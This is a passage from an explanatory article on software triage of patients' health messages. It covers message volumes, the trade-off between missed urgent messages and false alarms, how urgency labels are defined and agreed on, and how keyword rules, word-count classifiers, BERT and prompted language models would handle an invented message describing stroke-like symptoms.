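# Automated urgency triage of patients' health questions: missed urgent messages, false alarms and their costs

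## What is being sorted, and the two ways to get it wrong

Automated urgency triage is the use of software to sort patients' health questions by how soon they need attention. Nurses have long done this sorting in emergency departments and over the telephone. When a patient types a message to a clinic, a forum or a chatbot, the software labels it, for example as "urgent" or "routine", and the label affects who reads the message next and how soon. The software can label an urgent message routine, so that a person who needed help that day waits several days, or label a routine message urgent, so that a nurse drops other work to read a message that could have waited. Every real system makes both mistakes, and for a given model, reducing one usually increases the other.

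### Where the questions arrive

The best-documented channel is the patient portal, a clinic's secure website or app through which patients write to their care team. Jane Long of New York University and colleagues counted American portal messages in the records of 140 million patients, held in systems from Epic, the country's largest vendor of electronic health records. Those patients wrote 1.34 billion messages between 2020 and 2025, according to NYU Langone Health's *Digital health tools are reshaping healthcare*. The yearly average rose from 0.99 messages per patient to 2.50 (HealthDay, *Patient portals now routine part of health care*, 2026), which works out to about 350 million messages in 2025, or nearly a million a day. Most patients write rarely or never. Among those who sent at least one message, the yearly figure rose from 2.2 to 5.4, according to ReachMD.

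The messages added to the existing work. Over the same years, office visits rose from 2.37 to 2.77 per patient, and telephone contacts fell only slightly, from 2.33 to 2.20. Messages also increased outside the United States. In *Contacts with Patients in Croatian Family Medicine Practices*, the median practice handled 42 emails in 2019 and 3,669 in 2025, while its daily contacts of all kinds rose from 26 to about 70.

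Patients also send written questions through telehealth services. Telehealth visits are uncommon, at 0.19 per active patient in 2025 according to HealthExec's *Portal messaging proves ‘an expansion of between-visit care’*, but many health systems also offer structured e-visits, in which the patient describes a problem online and a clinician answers later. The AAMC, which represents American medical schools and teaching hospitals, surveyed 40 health systems and found that most of these e-visits go first to a shared clinical pool, much as portal messages do.

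Health questions posted on public forums and social media do not go to a clinic. Some people post there because they have no regular provider. The health policy organisation KFF found that 29% of Hispanic adults and 23% of Black adults gave this as a major reason for seeking health advice on social media, compared with 12% of White adults.

Chatbots are the newest channel and already a very large one. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT for health advice each week. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, in which 34% used chatbots for some health purpose, 25% used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% used them for a form of triage, to help decide whether to see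 a doctor.

The timing of questions also matters. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which draws on 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in panel, finds that health is the main subject of about one conversation in ten, peaking at about one in eight around five and six in the morning. OpenAI's data, reported in eMarketer's *1 in 4 regular ChatGPT users submit prompts about healthcare weekly*, place seven in ten health conversations outside normal clinic hours. At those times, patients often can't reach a nurse through any channel.

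### Who sorts them without software

A portal message addressed to a doctor usually goes to somebody else first. *Differences in Care Team Response to Patient Portal Messages by Patient Race* (Tang, Mishuris and colleagues, 2024) describes a common arrangement in which messages go to a central pool, where a triage nurse answers them or forwards them, sometimes to the attending physician. At Boston Medical Center, the hospital system studied, nurses replied to 31.1% of 57,704 message threads in 2021 and attending physicians to 19.5%. Elsewhere the first reader may be a medical assistant or an administrative staff member. *The Effects of an Online Patient Portal* describes a cancer clinic that created a full nursing role to triage messages after its nurses noticed that patients were sending them and worried about who would triage them. The nurses then complained that many of the questions fell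 outside what a nurse may decide alone.

Pools work reasonably fast for ordinary purposes. Rotenstein, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Physician Messaging by Race, Ethnicity, Insurance Type, and Preferred Language*, examined 1.27 million threads sent to primary care doctors at Mass General Brigham in 2021. The median first reply took 3.8 hours for White patients and 6.2 hours for Asian patients, with Black and Hispanic patients in between. But in each of these groups the slowest quarter of replies took more than 20 hours, and institutions commonly set themselves a standard of three business days. A clinic can meet that standard and still leave a message from Friday evening unanswered until Wednesday, which is acceptable for a question about a vaccination record but not for new weakness down one side of the body.

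Clinics know this, and many deal with it by telling patients not to send anything urgent. One doctor interviewed for *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care* (Apathy, Hicks and colleagues, 2024) gives new patients that instruction. This leaves the triage to patients, who are not well placed to do it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collected barriers from 366 studies, and one of them is uncertainty about what a "non-urgent" message is.

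Apathy and colleagues interviewed 11 primary care clinicians at MedStar Health and watched them work through their inboxes to learn which features of a message they used to set priorities. Most of them first opened the software's "Priority Items" section, where staff could put messages but patients could not. Outside that section, six of the 11 said they did no prioritising and went from top to bottom or bottom to top. They reasoned, sensibly, that every message has to be dealt with eventually, so ranking them takes extra time. The sample is small and comes from one health system, but the volume of messages supports their reasoning. University of Michigan's *Study finds family medicine physicians receive highest number of electronic in-basket messages* reports that 295 primary care doctors received about 15 inbox items per hour of clinic time in 2023, counting test results and refill requests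 along with patients' messages, or one every four minutes during hours meant for seeing patients.

The people in the pool have to judge messages quickly, with little of the patient's history in front of them, and their decisions follow some odd cues. Epocrates' *Portal triage tracks prose style, not clinical need* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3.6 million threads that Tang and a different group of co-authors published in 2026. Messages that opened with the clinician's last name got a reply from that clinician 38.7% of the time, compared with 25.7% for messages with no greeting. The rate was 49.7% for messages of more than 200 words and 21.0% for those of 25 words or fewer. The study measured who replied, not how ill the writer was, and a long message may describe a harder problem, so these figures don't show that staff are overlooking emergencies. Still, a frightened or breathless person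 might send a short message with no greeting. Software that sorts messages has to beat this imperfect human process.

Software that sorts messages by subject does not establish which ones are urgent, as Apathy and colleagues point out. A category such as "logistics" can include a request for an urgent appointment because an illness has flared up, along with messages that can wait, such as a cancellation or a note that the patient is running ten minutes late.

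### Counting both errors

The simplest urgency system is a yes/no classifier that either flags a message as urgent or leaves it unflagged. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages, of which 30 are truly urgent, and the system flags 90% of the urgent ones and correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged. Every message then falls into one of four groups.

| | Truly urgent (30) | Truly non-urgent (970) |
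|---|---|---|
| Flagged (124) | 27 caught (true positives) | 97 false alarms (false positives) |
| Unflagged (876) | 3 missed (false negatives) | 873 rightly left alone (true negatives) |

The standard measures are all ratios of these counts. The last column below gives the same measures for a system that never flags anything.

| Measure | Definition | This system | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
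| Prevalence | Share of all messages that are truly urgent | 3% | 3% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of truly urgent messages that the system flags | 90% | 0% |
| Specificity | Share of truly non-urgent messages that the system leaves unflagged | 90% | 100% |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | Share of flagged messages that are truly urgent | 22% | undefined |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged messages that are truly non-urgent | 99.7% | 97% |
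| Accuracy | Share of all messages with the right label | 90% | 97% |

Accuracy ranks these two systems in the wrong order. The one that does nothing scores 97%, because 970 of the 1,000 messages were not urgent, and beats the one that finds 27 of the 30 people who need help. When urgent messages are rare, accuracy mostly measures how rare they are. Negative predictive value has a milder version of this problem, since a system that misses every urgent message still gets a reassuring 97%.

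The figure that surprises most people is the 22%. A system that is right nine times out of ten on urgent messages, and nine times out of ten on the rest, is wrong about nearly four in five of the messages it flags. There is no trick in it. Ten per cent of a very large group (970) is a bigger number than 90% of a very small one (30). As a formula,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

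A system's positive predictive value depends on how common urgent messages are, even when its sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. The same system can have a positive predictive value of 90% on a test set where half the messages are urgent and about 8% in a clinic where 1% are, with 99 false alarms for every nine urgent messages caught. A reported positive predictive value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of urgent messages in the test set. The 3% used here is an assumption made for convenience, and the true share depends on the clinic and on what its staff count as urgent.

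Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall for one class. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so the example's 22% precision and 90% recall give an F1 of 0.35 for the urgent class. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all classes. The non-urgent class here has an F1 of 0.95, which lifts the macro-F1 to 0.65 (the system that never flags anything gets 0.49, if its F1 on urgent messages is counted as zero). F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, so it weights the two kinds of error equally. A classifier with 27 catches, 3 misses and 97 false alarms therefore gets the same F1 as one with 27 catches, 97 misses and 3 false alarms, although nobody running a clinic would regard them as equally good.

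Because urgent messages are rare, sensitivity, the important measure, is also hard to estimate. If a test set of 1,000 messages holds 30 urgent ones and the system catches 27, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 74% to 97%, so the system could be missing one urgent message in four or one in thirty. The 970 non-urgent messages are enough to estimate its specificity, and therefore its false alarm rate, to within about two percentage points either way.

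Many systems compute a score for each message and flag those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more urgent messages but raises more false alarms, so any reported sensitivity applies only to a particular threshold. A message counts as "truly urgent" if it is labelled urgent in the reference standard, the set of labels against which researchers score the system. Those labels usually come from clinicians, who can be mistaken. Where there are several levels of urgency, such as emergency, same day and routine, under-triage means giving a case too low a level, and over-triage means giving it too high a level. Under-triage covers both an emergency labelled "same day" and an emergency labelled "routine", although the second error is worse.

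### One label, three uses

The consequences of 3 misses and 97 false alarms depend on what the clinic or company does with the label. Guo and colleagues list studies in which language models do different jobs: sending messages to the right clinic, assigning them urgency levels, or detecting emergencies in real time.

The mildest use is to move flagged messages up a clinician's queue. Someone was going to read all 1,000 anyway, so a false alarm adds almost no reading and only makes other messages wait a little longer. A positive predictive value of 22% is rather good here, because the first 124 messages the nurse opens contain 27 urgent ones, while 124 picked at random would contain about four. The three missed urgent messages still get read, but only after all the flagged ones, so some will wait longer than if the nurse had worked in order of arrival.

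A clinic can instead use the label to interrupt someone, for instance by paging the nurse on call. Each of the 97 false alarms then takes a person away from other work, and false alarms make up nearly four-fifths of the interruptions. People who get many false alarms begin to pay less attention to alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue, and may then overlook a correct one. A missed message stays in the ordinary queue and is handled as it would have been without the software, as long as staff keep reading the queue as carefully as before and do not come to assume that anything serious would have set off an alert.

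The third use is to tell the patient directly to seek emergency care. This is the only use available to a chatbot with no clinic attached, and its urgency label may just be a sentence in the reply, or the absence of one. A false alarm sends someone to an emergency department unnecessarily, which burdens both the patient and the people waiting there. A miss is more serious than in the other two uses because there may be no one else to catch it. In a KFF poll from early 2026, reported by TribLive, 58% of adults who had used AI for advice about their physical health followed up with a doctor or other health professional. Most of the others had only themselves to catch anything the chatbot missed.

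## How "urgent" is defined and who supplies the labels

A classifier learns what counts as urgent entirely from labels. During training, it adjusts until its outputs match the labels on a set of example messages. Researchers then test it by counting how often its outputs match the labels on other messages. A large language model (LLM), a general text model that follows written instructions, can skip the training, but researchers still score it against labels that someone assigned, so in both cases the measured sensitivity is only as reliable as the labeller's judgement.

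Emergency departments have an accepted scale for urgency, the five-level Emergency Severity Index. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues note in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) that no such scale exists for messages to ordinary clinics. Clinicians also judge urgency differently depending on their specialty, their experience and whether they work in a city or the countryside. Each research group therefore writes its own definition.

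### Two classes, four actions, six levels

The simplest scheme has two classes. In *When Curiosity Signals Danger*, Goncharok, Shifman and colleagues (2025) sorted questions about medicines into "critical", such as one about taking ibuprofen with blood thinners, and "general", such as one about splitting a metformin pill to lower the dose. Two classes are quick to apply and easy to score, but "critical" then covers everything from calling an ambulance to phoning a pharmacist within hours.

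Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, defined four classes by what should happen next, so the labeller has to decide how long the patient can wait. Their questions came from HealthCareMagic, a website where doctors answer questions from the public. A runny nose for two days without fever is self-care. A 68-year-old man with painful urination, who had earlier stopped a course of antibiotics too soon, should schedule a visit within days or weeks. A surgical wound that is getting redder and oozing pus needs a clinician's review within 24 to 48 hours. Severe abdominal pain that has spread over two weeks and now makes walking painful calls for emergency referral.

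The definitions still leave much undecided. Zhou and Li refined their guideline over six rounds, starting with a pilot in which two researchers labelled 50 questions and compared their decisions. Under the finished rules, labellers go by the most severe signal in the message, choose the higher level when two neighbouring ones both fit, and escalate sooner for infants, older people, pregnant patients and people with weakened immunity. Yet one of the examples they chose as a clear case describes a patient with three past heart attacks and an aneurysm who gets a tight chest and becomes breathless on lying down, and who had been up for hours the night before. They labelled it for review within 24 to 48 hours. A cautious clinician might well send this patient to an emergency department, and the rule about choosing the higher level also supports a more urgent label.

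PMR-Bench, the set of 1,569 messages that Gatto and colleagues built to train and test models, uses six urgency levels. The last column below matches each level to the nearest of Zhou and Li's four actions.

| Level | What the patient needs | Example message | Nearest of the four actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency care now | Very short of breath today | Emergency referral |
| 2 | Same-day care, though life is not in danger | Fever of 102°F and spots in the throat | Clinician review in 24–48 hours |
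| 3 | A visit within one to three days | Lingering back pain after a fall a few days ago | Clinician review in 24–48 hours, or schedule a visit |
| 4 | A visit at any time | A cough that has come and gone for a month | Schedule a visit |
| 5 | Advice from a distance, no visit | A stuffy nose, and which medicine to take | Self-care |
| 6 | No medical attention | Slight sniffles, and where to get a COVID test | Self-care |

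The two scales match only loosely. Zhou and Li's self-care means no contact with a clinician, while the person with the stuffy nose at Level 5 gets advice from one. Their 24-to-48-hour class overlaps both Level 2 and Level 3. Other scales divide urgency differently. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* sorts 227 online queries into three levels. The top level includes any condition that might be serious or progress rapidly, so a heart attack and a fast-spreading skin infection would get the same label.

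A yes/no classifier needs a cutoff on such a scale, and the choice of cutoff changes the results. Of the 388 real portal messages in PMR-Bench, 34 are at Level 1, 68 at Level 2 and 79 at Level 3. The prevalence of urgent messages is 9% if only Level 1 counts as urgent, 26% if Level 2 is included and 47% if Level 3 is included as well. Gatto and colleagues had selected messages about new symptoms, so these are not the shares in an ordinary inbox. A system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at either cutoff would have a positive predictive value of 46% if only Level 1 counts as urgent and 89% if all three levels do.

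### Clinicians who read the message

Clinicians are the obvious people to supply labels, and *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful recent example. It used 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes, excluding purely administrative ones. Three physicians read each message without seeing each other's labels or any software's output. They recorded whether the message contained a safety hazard, what kind it was, and what should be done, on an eight-point scale from self-care to emergency services. A majority vote settled most disagreements and a senior physician settled the rest. The physicians found hazards in 165 messages (8.2%).

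To show how far labellers agree, researchers usually report kappa. Raw agreement has the same weakness as accuracy, since two people who both write "routine" nearly every time will agree nearly every time. Kappa takes out the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the earlier example, 30 of 1,000 messages were urgent and the system flagged 124. It agreed with its reference standard on 90% of the 1,000 messages. Because the system left 87.6% unflagged and the reference standard labelled 97% non-urgent, random labelling in those proportions would give 85.3% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.32. A system that never flagged anything would agree on 97% of the messages but have a kappa of 0. Cohen's kappa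 is used for two fixed labellers, and Fleiss' kappa for larger panels or cases where different people label different messages.

Basu and colleagues' physicians agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82 on whether there was a hazard and 0.76 on its category. Specialists who sort cases into finer grades often agree less. In *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, four rheumatologists triaged the same 20 referral letters with a kappa of 0.596. All four chose the same category for only half of the letters, though their ratings differed by at most one category in 98.3% of pairwise comparisons. In *Real-World Performance of a New Online Eye Symptom Triage Tool (Eye+Dot)*, the kappa between two ophthalmologists was 0.22. An American eye clinic had reported a kappa of 0.91 between its triage tool and the reference standard, and the Eye+Dot study suggests that the width of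 the categories may explain part of the gap. The American tool had to sort cases into three groups that few people confuse: same-day cases, those that could wait one to four weeks, and those with no urgency.

Patients' own urgency ratings are no substitute for clinicians' labels. *Low agreement among patients and clinicians about urgency and safety to wait* compared matched answers from the two groups in after-hours primary care and found that they agreed poorly. This also matters for the common instruction to patients not to send urgent messages through the portal, since patients and clinicians may not mean the same thing by "urgent".

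A clinician who labels messages for a study cannot ring the patient to ask whether the pain is getting worse. Access to the medical record helps. For one part of PMR-Bench, triage nurses and physicians compared pairs of messages with each patient's record attached, and they often used the record to decide between two patients who seemed about equally urgent. Gatto and colleagues paid them $50 an hour and, because of the cost, had only 20 pairs labelled twice. The two labellers agreed on 17 of these (85%), but with so few pairs the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 95%.

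### Working backwards from the reply

Clinics already hold many expert judgements of urgency in their staff's replies to patients. Gatto and colleagues used such replies to label most of PMR-Bench. An LLM read each clinician's reply and assigned the patient's original message a level on the six-level scale. For example, it assigned Level 1 if the clinician wrote "go to the emergency department" and Level 5 if the clinician suggested a decongestant. OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled public posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer questions. A much smaller model, GPT-OSS 20B, labelled the hospital's portal messages, which had to stay on a secure computer. The researchers discarded replies that the model found unclear, then paired messages from different levels. For each test pair, they prompted an LLM in two different ways to judge from the replies which patient was more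 urgent. They kept the pair only if the LLM found the answer clear both times and agreed with the original label.

Labels taken from doctors' real replies have an advantage besides low cost. A doctor who answers a portal message is responsible for that patient and can open the record, so the reply is a more serious judgement than a label given for research. But replies also reflect things unrelated to the patient's condition. "I can see you tomorrow" is Gatto and colleagues' model answer for Level 3, and a doctor with a full diary might offer the same patient an appointment next week, which would make it Level 4. An alarmed nurse may phone the patient and leave only a bland written reply. And if the doctor overlooked a warning sign, the label repeats the mistake. A system that noticed the sign would then be marked wrong, even though it is meant to catch what busy staff miss.

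The filtering also makes the test easier than triaging a real inbox, where many messages are like the ones it removes, the pairs whose replies left room for doubt. For the sample inbox of real portal messages, the researchers also picked each message by hand, checking that its label fitted the definition. They had good reasons, because the smaller model was less reliable and they wanted clean data, but the ranking scores that models later achieved on PMR-Bench were measured on these clearer cases.

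### Letting a language model decide

Having an LLM label the patient's message directly is cheaper still. Zhou and Li had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, label 1,040 HealthCareMagic questions according to their guideline. They used 700 of those labels, uncorrected, to train simpler classifiers. For the 300 questions in the test set, two researchers reviewed every label and discussed the doubtful ones. They changed 114 labels (38%), and Zhou and Li report a kappa of 0.35 between the model's labels and the final ones.

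The reviewers corrected many labels even though the model had detailed written rules, which is evidence against treating an LLM's labels as ground truth. It is weaker evidence that the model was wrong, because the reviewers were researchers and no clinician checked the final labels. Zhou and Li did not keep the two reviewers' separate first decisions in a usable form, so nobody can calculate how often the reviewers disagreed with each other. The model was no worse than a third reviewer if their kappa was also around 0.35, but poor if it was 0.8. The model did much better on 40 questions chosen as clear examples, where the reviewers kept 85% of its labels and kappa was 0.86.

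The reviewers probably lowered the urgency of more labels than they raised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 put 40% of the 700 training questions into the two most urgent classes, while the reviewers' final labels put 21% of the test questions there. If the two sets were alike to begin with, the model assigned those classes about twice as often as the reviewers did. A classifier trained on the uncorrected labels would also overrate urgency, and would appear to raise too many false alarms when tested against the reviewers' labels. Neither share shows how common urgent questions are on the website, because Zhou and Li enriched the sample by searching for alarming phrases such as "can't breathe". Even with this enrichment, the test set has only 26 emergencies.

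Some researchers have an LLM write both the messages and the urgency labels, so neither comes from a patient or clinician. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a small model trained on such messages reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 for urgency on a synthetic test set, while Qwen, an LLM with no training on the task, scored 0.295. Part of that gap could exist because the two LLMs apply different definitions of "urgent", since the small model was trained on enough of the generator's labels to imitate them and Qwen was not.

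### Waiting to see what happened

Using hospital admission as the label seems to avoid disagreement over what counts as urgent, since hospital records show who was admitted and no panel has to decide. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven LLMs on 39,375 cases from a Greek emergency department, scoring them both against the urgency level that physicians had assigned on arrival and on whether they could predict admission.

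Admission is still a poor measure of urgency. A severe allergic reaction is an emergency even if the patient goes home a few hours after treatment, and a frail person with a minor illness may be admitted because nobody is at home to help. Prompt care can also prevent the outcome that would have marked a message as urgent. Moreover, an emergency visit may follow a message purely by coincidence. Basu and colleagues' patients averaged 3.99 emergency visits a year, or nearly eight per 100 patients each week, which is about as common as the hazards the physicians found in the messages. A rule that labels a message urgent if an emergency visit follows within a week would therefore count many unrelated visits.

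### The 650 medication questions

Goncharok and colleagues' dataset shows how much urgency labels can depend on a loose definition. They labelled 650 questions, about 100 of them as critical, and described them as posts from online forums. But they name as their source a medication dataset from the MedInfo 2019 conference. Ben Abacha, Mrabet and colleagues built it, in *Bridging the Gap Between Consumers’ Medication Questions and Trusted Answers*, from 674 questions that people had submitted to MedlinePlus, the US government's consumer health website. The questions average seven words, which is rarely enough to tell whether anyone is ill. People asked what colour a prednisone tablet is and how to pronounce Humira; 51 questions concern drug interactions and 10 concern overdoses.

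The "critical" label combines hazard, meaning that something could do serious harm, with urgency, meaning that someone must act soon. Taking ibuprofen with blood thinners is a hazard because it raises the risk of bleeding. Someone who asks before taking the first tablet can wait for a pharmacist's answer, but someone who has taken both for a week and is now vomiting blood needs help immediately. Basu and colleagues avoided this problem by recording the hazard and the recommended action separately. The label can also depend on facts that the question leaves out. Goncharok and colleagues labelled a question about drinking grapefruit juice with "my medication" as "general", although grapefruit interacts badly with some drugs and the writer does not name the drug.

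Always answering "general" would be right on about 550 of the 650 questions, an accuracy of about 0.85. Every classical model in the results table falls short of that baseline. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model working from a prompt and a few examples, scored at least 0.85 on both accuracy and F1, and its accuracy barely beats the baseline. BioBERT, a small language model pre-trained on biomedical papers and then fine-tuned (trained further) on these labels, scored at least 0.90 on both measures.

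Goncharok and colleagues held back 20% of the questions for testing, or 130 questions, about 20 of them critical if the split kept the original proportions. They report an F1 of 0.90 for BioBERT but do not say which class it refers to. On such a split, it cannot be the critical class. An accuracy of 92% means about ten errors. Even if BioBERT caught all 20 critical questions and all ten errors were false alarms, its F1 on that class would be 40 / (40 + 10), or 0.80. The reported F1 must therefore describe the general class or some average weighted towards it. A system that never flags anything would get an F1 of 0.92 on the general class.

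Neither the text nor the results table gives recall on the critical questions, which a clinic would want to know. Anywhere from none to all of the ten errors could be missed critical questions. With only 20 critical questions, any recall estimate would also be imprecise. If 18 were caught, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 97%. Goncharok and colleagues also do not say who labelled the questions or how often the labellers agreed.

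### What disagreement does to measured sensitivity

Errors in the labels can make a perfect system look bad. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 messages are truly urgent and that one clinician labels them all, catching 27 of the 30 and wrongly marking 2% of the other 970 as urgent. The reference standard would then contain 46 "urgent" messages, 19 of them mistakes. A system that flagged exactly the right 30 would match only 27 of the 46, for a measured sensitivity of 59%. A system that copied the clinician's labels would score 100%, despite missing three urgent messages. The 2% error rate has such a large effect because urgent messages are rare, which is also why a system's false alarms can outnumber its correct ones.

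Using more labellers helps if they make different mistakes. If three clinicians of this quality make independent errors and a majority vote decides each label, the perfect system's measured sensitivity rises to about 96%. In practice their errors are less independent, because they all read the same vague messages.

Kappa gives a rough ceiling for the sensitivity a system can be expected to reach. If two labellers call the same share of messages urgent, one scored against the other has a sensitivity of κ + (1 − κ) × prevalence. This is about 83% for Basu and colleagues' physicians, who had a kappa of 0.82 and a prevalence of 8.2%. A kappa of 0.6 would lower it to 63%. So a system that reaches 80% against a single physician's labels may be doing about as well as a second physician would, and a claim of 95% against such labels deserves some suspicion. Basu and colleagues used a majority vote,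 which should raise the ceiling. They also mark which messages went to the senior physician, so other researchers can rescore the systems without the cases the panel found hardest.

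## How a model judges a single message

Suppose a 67-year-old woman sends her clinic this message at nine in the morning:

> Hello, could I get a refill of my lisinopril? I have about a week left. Same pharmacy as before. No chest pain, and the dizziness I had last month is gone. Also my left arm has been a bit week since this morning, I probably slept on it.

Lisinopril lowers blood pressure. Only the last line of the message is urgent, because sudden weakness in one arm is a classic sign of a stroke, and stroke treatment works best in the first few hours. Zhou and Li's guideline puts a sudden neurological deficit in its top class, emergency referral.

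The message is short but difficult for software. The patient denies chest pain and mentions dizziness that has passed. She misspells "weak" and offers a harmless explanation for the weakness. She also doesn't mention that she has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, although it is in her medical record.

### Keyword rules

The oldest method uses a list of phrases. The program searches the message for each phrase, adds points for every match and flags the message if the total is high enough. This method needs no training data, and anyone can check why it flagged a message.

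Zhou and Li published the lists they used to find alarming questions for their dataset. The lists show how keyword rules behave, although Zhou and Li didn't build them for triage. One list holds strong emergency phrases such as "can't breathe", and another holds moderate ones such as "chest pain" and "stroke". A third holds words that signal the past, such as "had" and "last month", which lower a message's priority because they often describe something that is over.

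The only emergency phrase that matches in the invented message is "chest pain", from the sentence in which the patient says she has none. "Had" and "last month", which refer to her earlier dizziness, also match and lower the priority. Her arm weakness matches nothing and so doesn't affect the result, because the emergency lists include "paralyzed" and "can't move" but not weakness.

A programmer could add a rule for "arm" near "weak", but it would miss this message because of the misspelling. A rule for "arm" alone would flag it, but if the program matches letters instead of whole words, it would also flag every message containing "pharmacy". Negation is easier to fix. *ContextD*, a paper on interpreting medical terms in Dutch records, reviews programs that work out which words a "no" or "not" applies to. One reached 95% precision and recall on clinical notes, while another got the full span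 of words right 71% of the time. Patients write less regularly than doctors do. Even perfect handling of negation would only remove the false match here, and the program would then not flag the message at all.

Basu and colleagues tried hand-written keyword and pattern rules on their 2,000 Medicaid messages. The rules found 10 of the 165 hazards and raised 32 false alarms.

### Counting words

Instead of having a person choose the phrases, a program can learn from labelled messages which words go with urgency. It first turns each message into a list of numbers, one for each word in its vocabulary. The usual numbers are TF-IDF weights (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which are high for words that appear often in this message but rarely in others. In a common form,

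weight = (times the word appears in the message) × log(number of messages / number of messages containing the word).

If 600 of 700 training messages contain "my" and seven contain "refill", one appearance of "my" counts for only 0.15, while one of "refill" counts for 4.6.

Logistic regression then multiplies each weight by a coefficient learned in training, adds up the results and converts the sum *s* into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−s). Suppose the sum starts at −3.0 because urgent messages are rare. In this message "refill" contributes −1.2, "pharmacy" −0.8, "chest pain" +1.5, "dizziness" +0.6, "arm" +0.5 and all the other words together +0.3. (These figures are invented.) The total is −2.1, a probability of 11%. Without the words "no chest pain" the total would be −3.6, or about 3%, so the patient's denial of chest pain roughly quadruples the probability. Because she misspelled "weak"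 as "week", the program counts two mentions of the unit of time. If "weak" were worth +1.0, the correct spelling would have raised the probability to 25%.

Word counts ignore order, which is why "no" has so little effect. Zhou and Li's version also counted pairs of neighbouring words, so "no chest" could get its own negative coefficient if enough training messages contained it. Routine text cleaning can make the problem worse. Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications*, removed common English words with NLTK, a widely used software library. NLTK's standard list of these words includes "no", "not" and "had", so "no chest pain" becomes "chest pain".

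The coefficients also depend on the clinic that supplied the training messages. In most clinics "refill" suggests a routine request, but an epilepsy patient who runs out of tablets may have a seizure. For *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues had five epilepsy specialists label 503 portal messages. According to the study's supplement, a majority of the specialists judged 19 of 73 prescription messages urgent (26%), compared with 40 of 333 general medical questions (12%). A word-count model trained on these messages would probably give "refill" a coefficient that raises the urgency score, which would cause false alarms in an ordinary practice.

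The early portal classifiers worked this way, though they sorted messages by topic, not urgency. Cronin and colleagues (2017), in *A comparison of rule-based and machine learning approaches*, used 3,253 messages sorted by hand into medical, logistical, informational, social and other communications. A message could belong to several types, as the invented message does, so they measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of types that both the program and the human labelers assigned divided by the number that either assigned. Logistic regression scored 0.861 and hand-written rules 0.674. Topic is easier to classify than urgency because words like "insurance" and "thanks" reveal it.

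### A fine-tuned BERT model

BERT-type models, which Google introduced in 2018, take word order into account. The model splits the message into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from the other tokens to each token's vector, in proportions that the network computes from the vectors. After a dozen layers, the vector for "pain" in "no chest pain" differs from the one in "bad chest pain", and the vector for the misspelled "week" in "my left arm has been a bit week" differs from the one in "I have about a week".

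A final layer turns a vector for the whole message into one score per class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of class *k* = e^(score of *k*) / sum of e^(score) over all classes.

Suppose the model gives the invented message scores of 0.5 for "self-care", 2.0 for "schedule a visit", 1.2 for "review within 24 to 48 hours" and 0.3 for "emergency referral". These scores convert to probabilities of 12%, 54%, 24% and 10%. The model outputs "schedule a visit", the most probable class, although the two urgent classes have a combined probability of 34%.

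Such a model can represent the difference between "no chest pain" and "chest pain", but it has to learn from examples how that difference affects urgency. Zhou and Li fine-tuned BioBERT on 700 questions, 91 of them labeled as emergencies. Probably very few of those 91 were refill requests that mentioned stroke symptoms in the last line, so the model could easily learn that messages that begin as refill requests are routine. BioBERT was first trained on biomedical papers, whose writers don't use informal, misspelled phrases such as "a bit week" to describe a weak arm.

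A model can also miss an urgent detail because the message is too long. Zhou and Li's BioBERT used at most 256 tokens per question, although their dataset allowed questions of up to 500. Software usually cuts the excess from the end. The invented message is short enough to fit, but if the patient had first written 300 words about her prescription, BioBERT would not have received the line about her arm.

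### A prompted LLM

An LLM is a much bigger network that also uses attention. In its basic training, it learns to predict the next token in a text. To use one for triage, a programmer writes a prompt with instructions, adds the patient's message and has the model continue the text. The label is the continuation to which the model assigns the highest probability.

Zhou and Li's prompt defines the four classes, gives rules for difficult cases and requires a short structured answer with a label, a confidence level and a flag for missing information. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and capped the commercial models' answers at 100 tokens, which left little room for written reasoning. The stated confidence may be unreliable because it is also generated text, and a model can write "high" without having calculated any probability.

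The invented message fits two of the prompt's definitions. The prompt puts medication questions under self-care and stroke-like symptoms under emergency referral, and its rule is to go by the most severe signal. A good LLM will almost certainly read "week" as "weak", and it won't mistake "no chest pain" for chest pain. The last line is harder to judge. Neurological symptoms that are not sudden belong one class below emergency referral, so the label depends on whether "since this morning" counts as sudden and on how much weight the model gives to "I probably slept on it", an ordinary explanation that is usually true.

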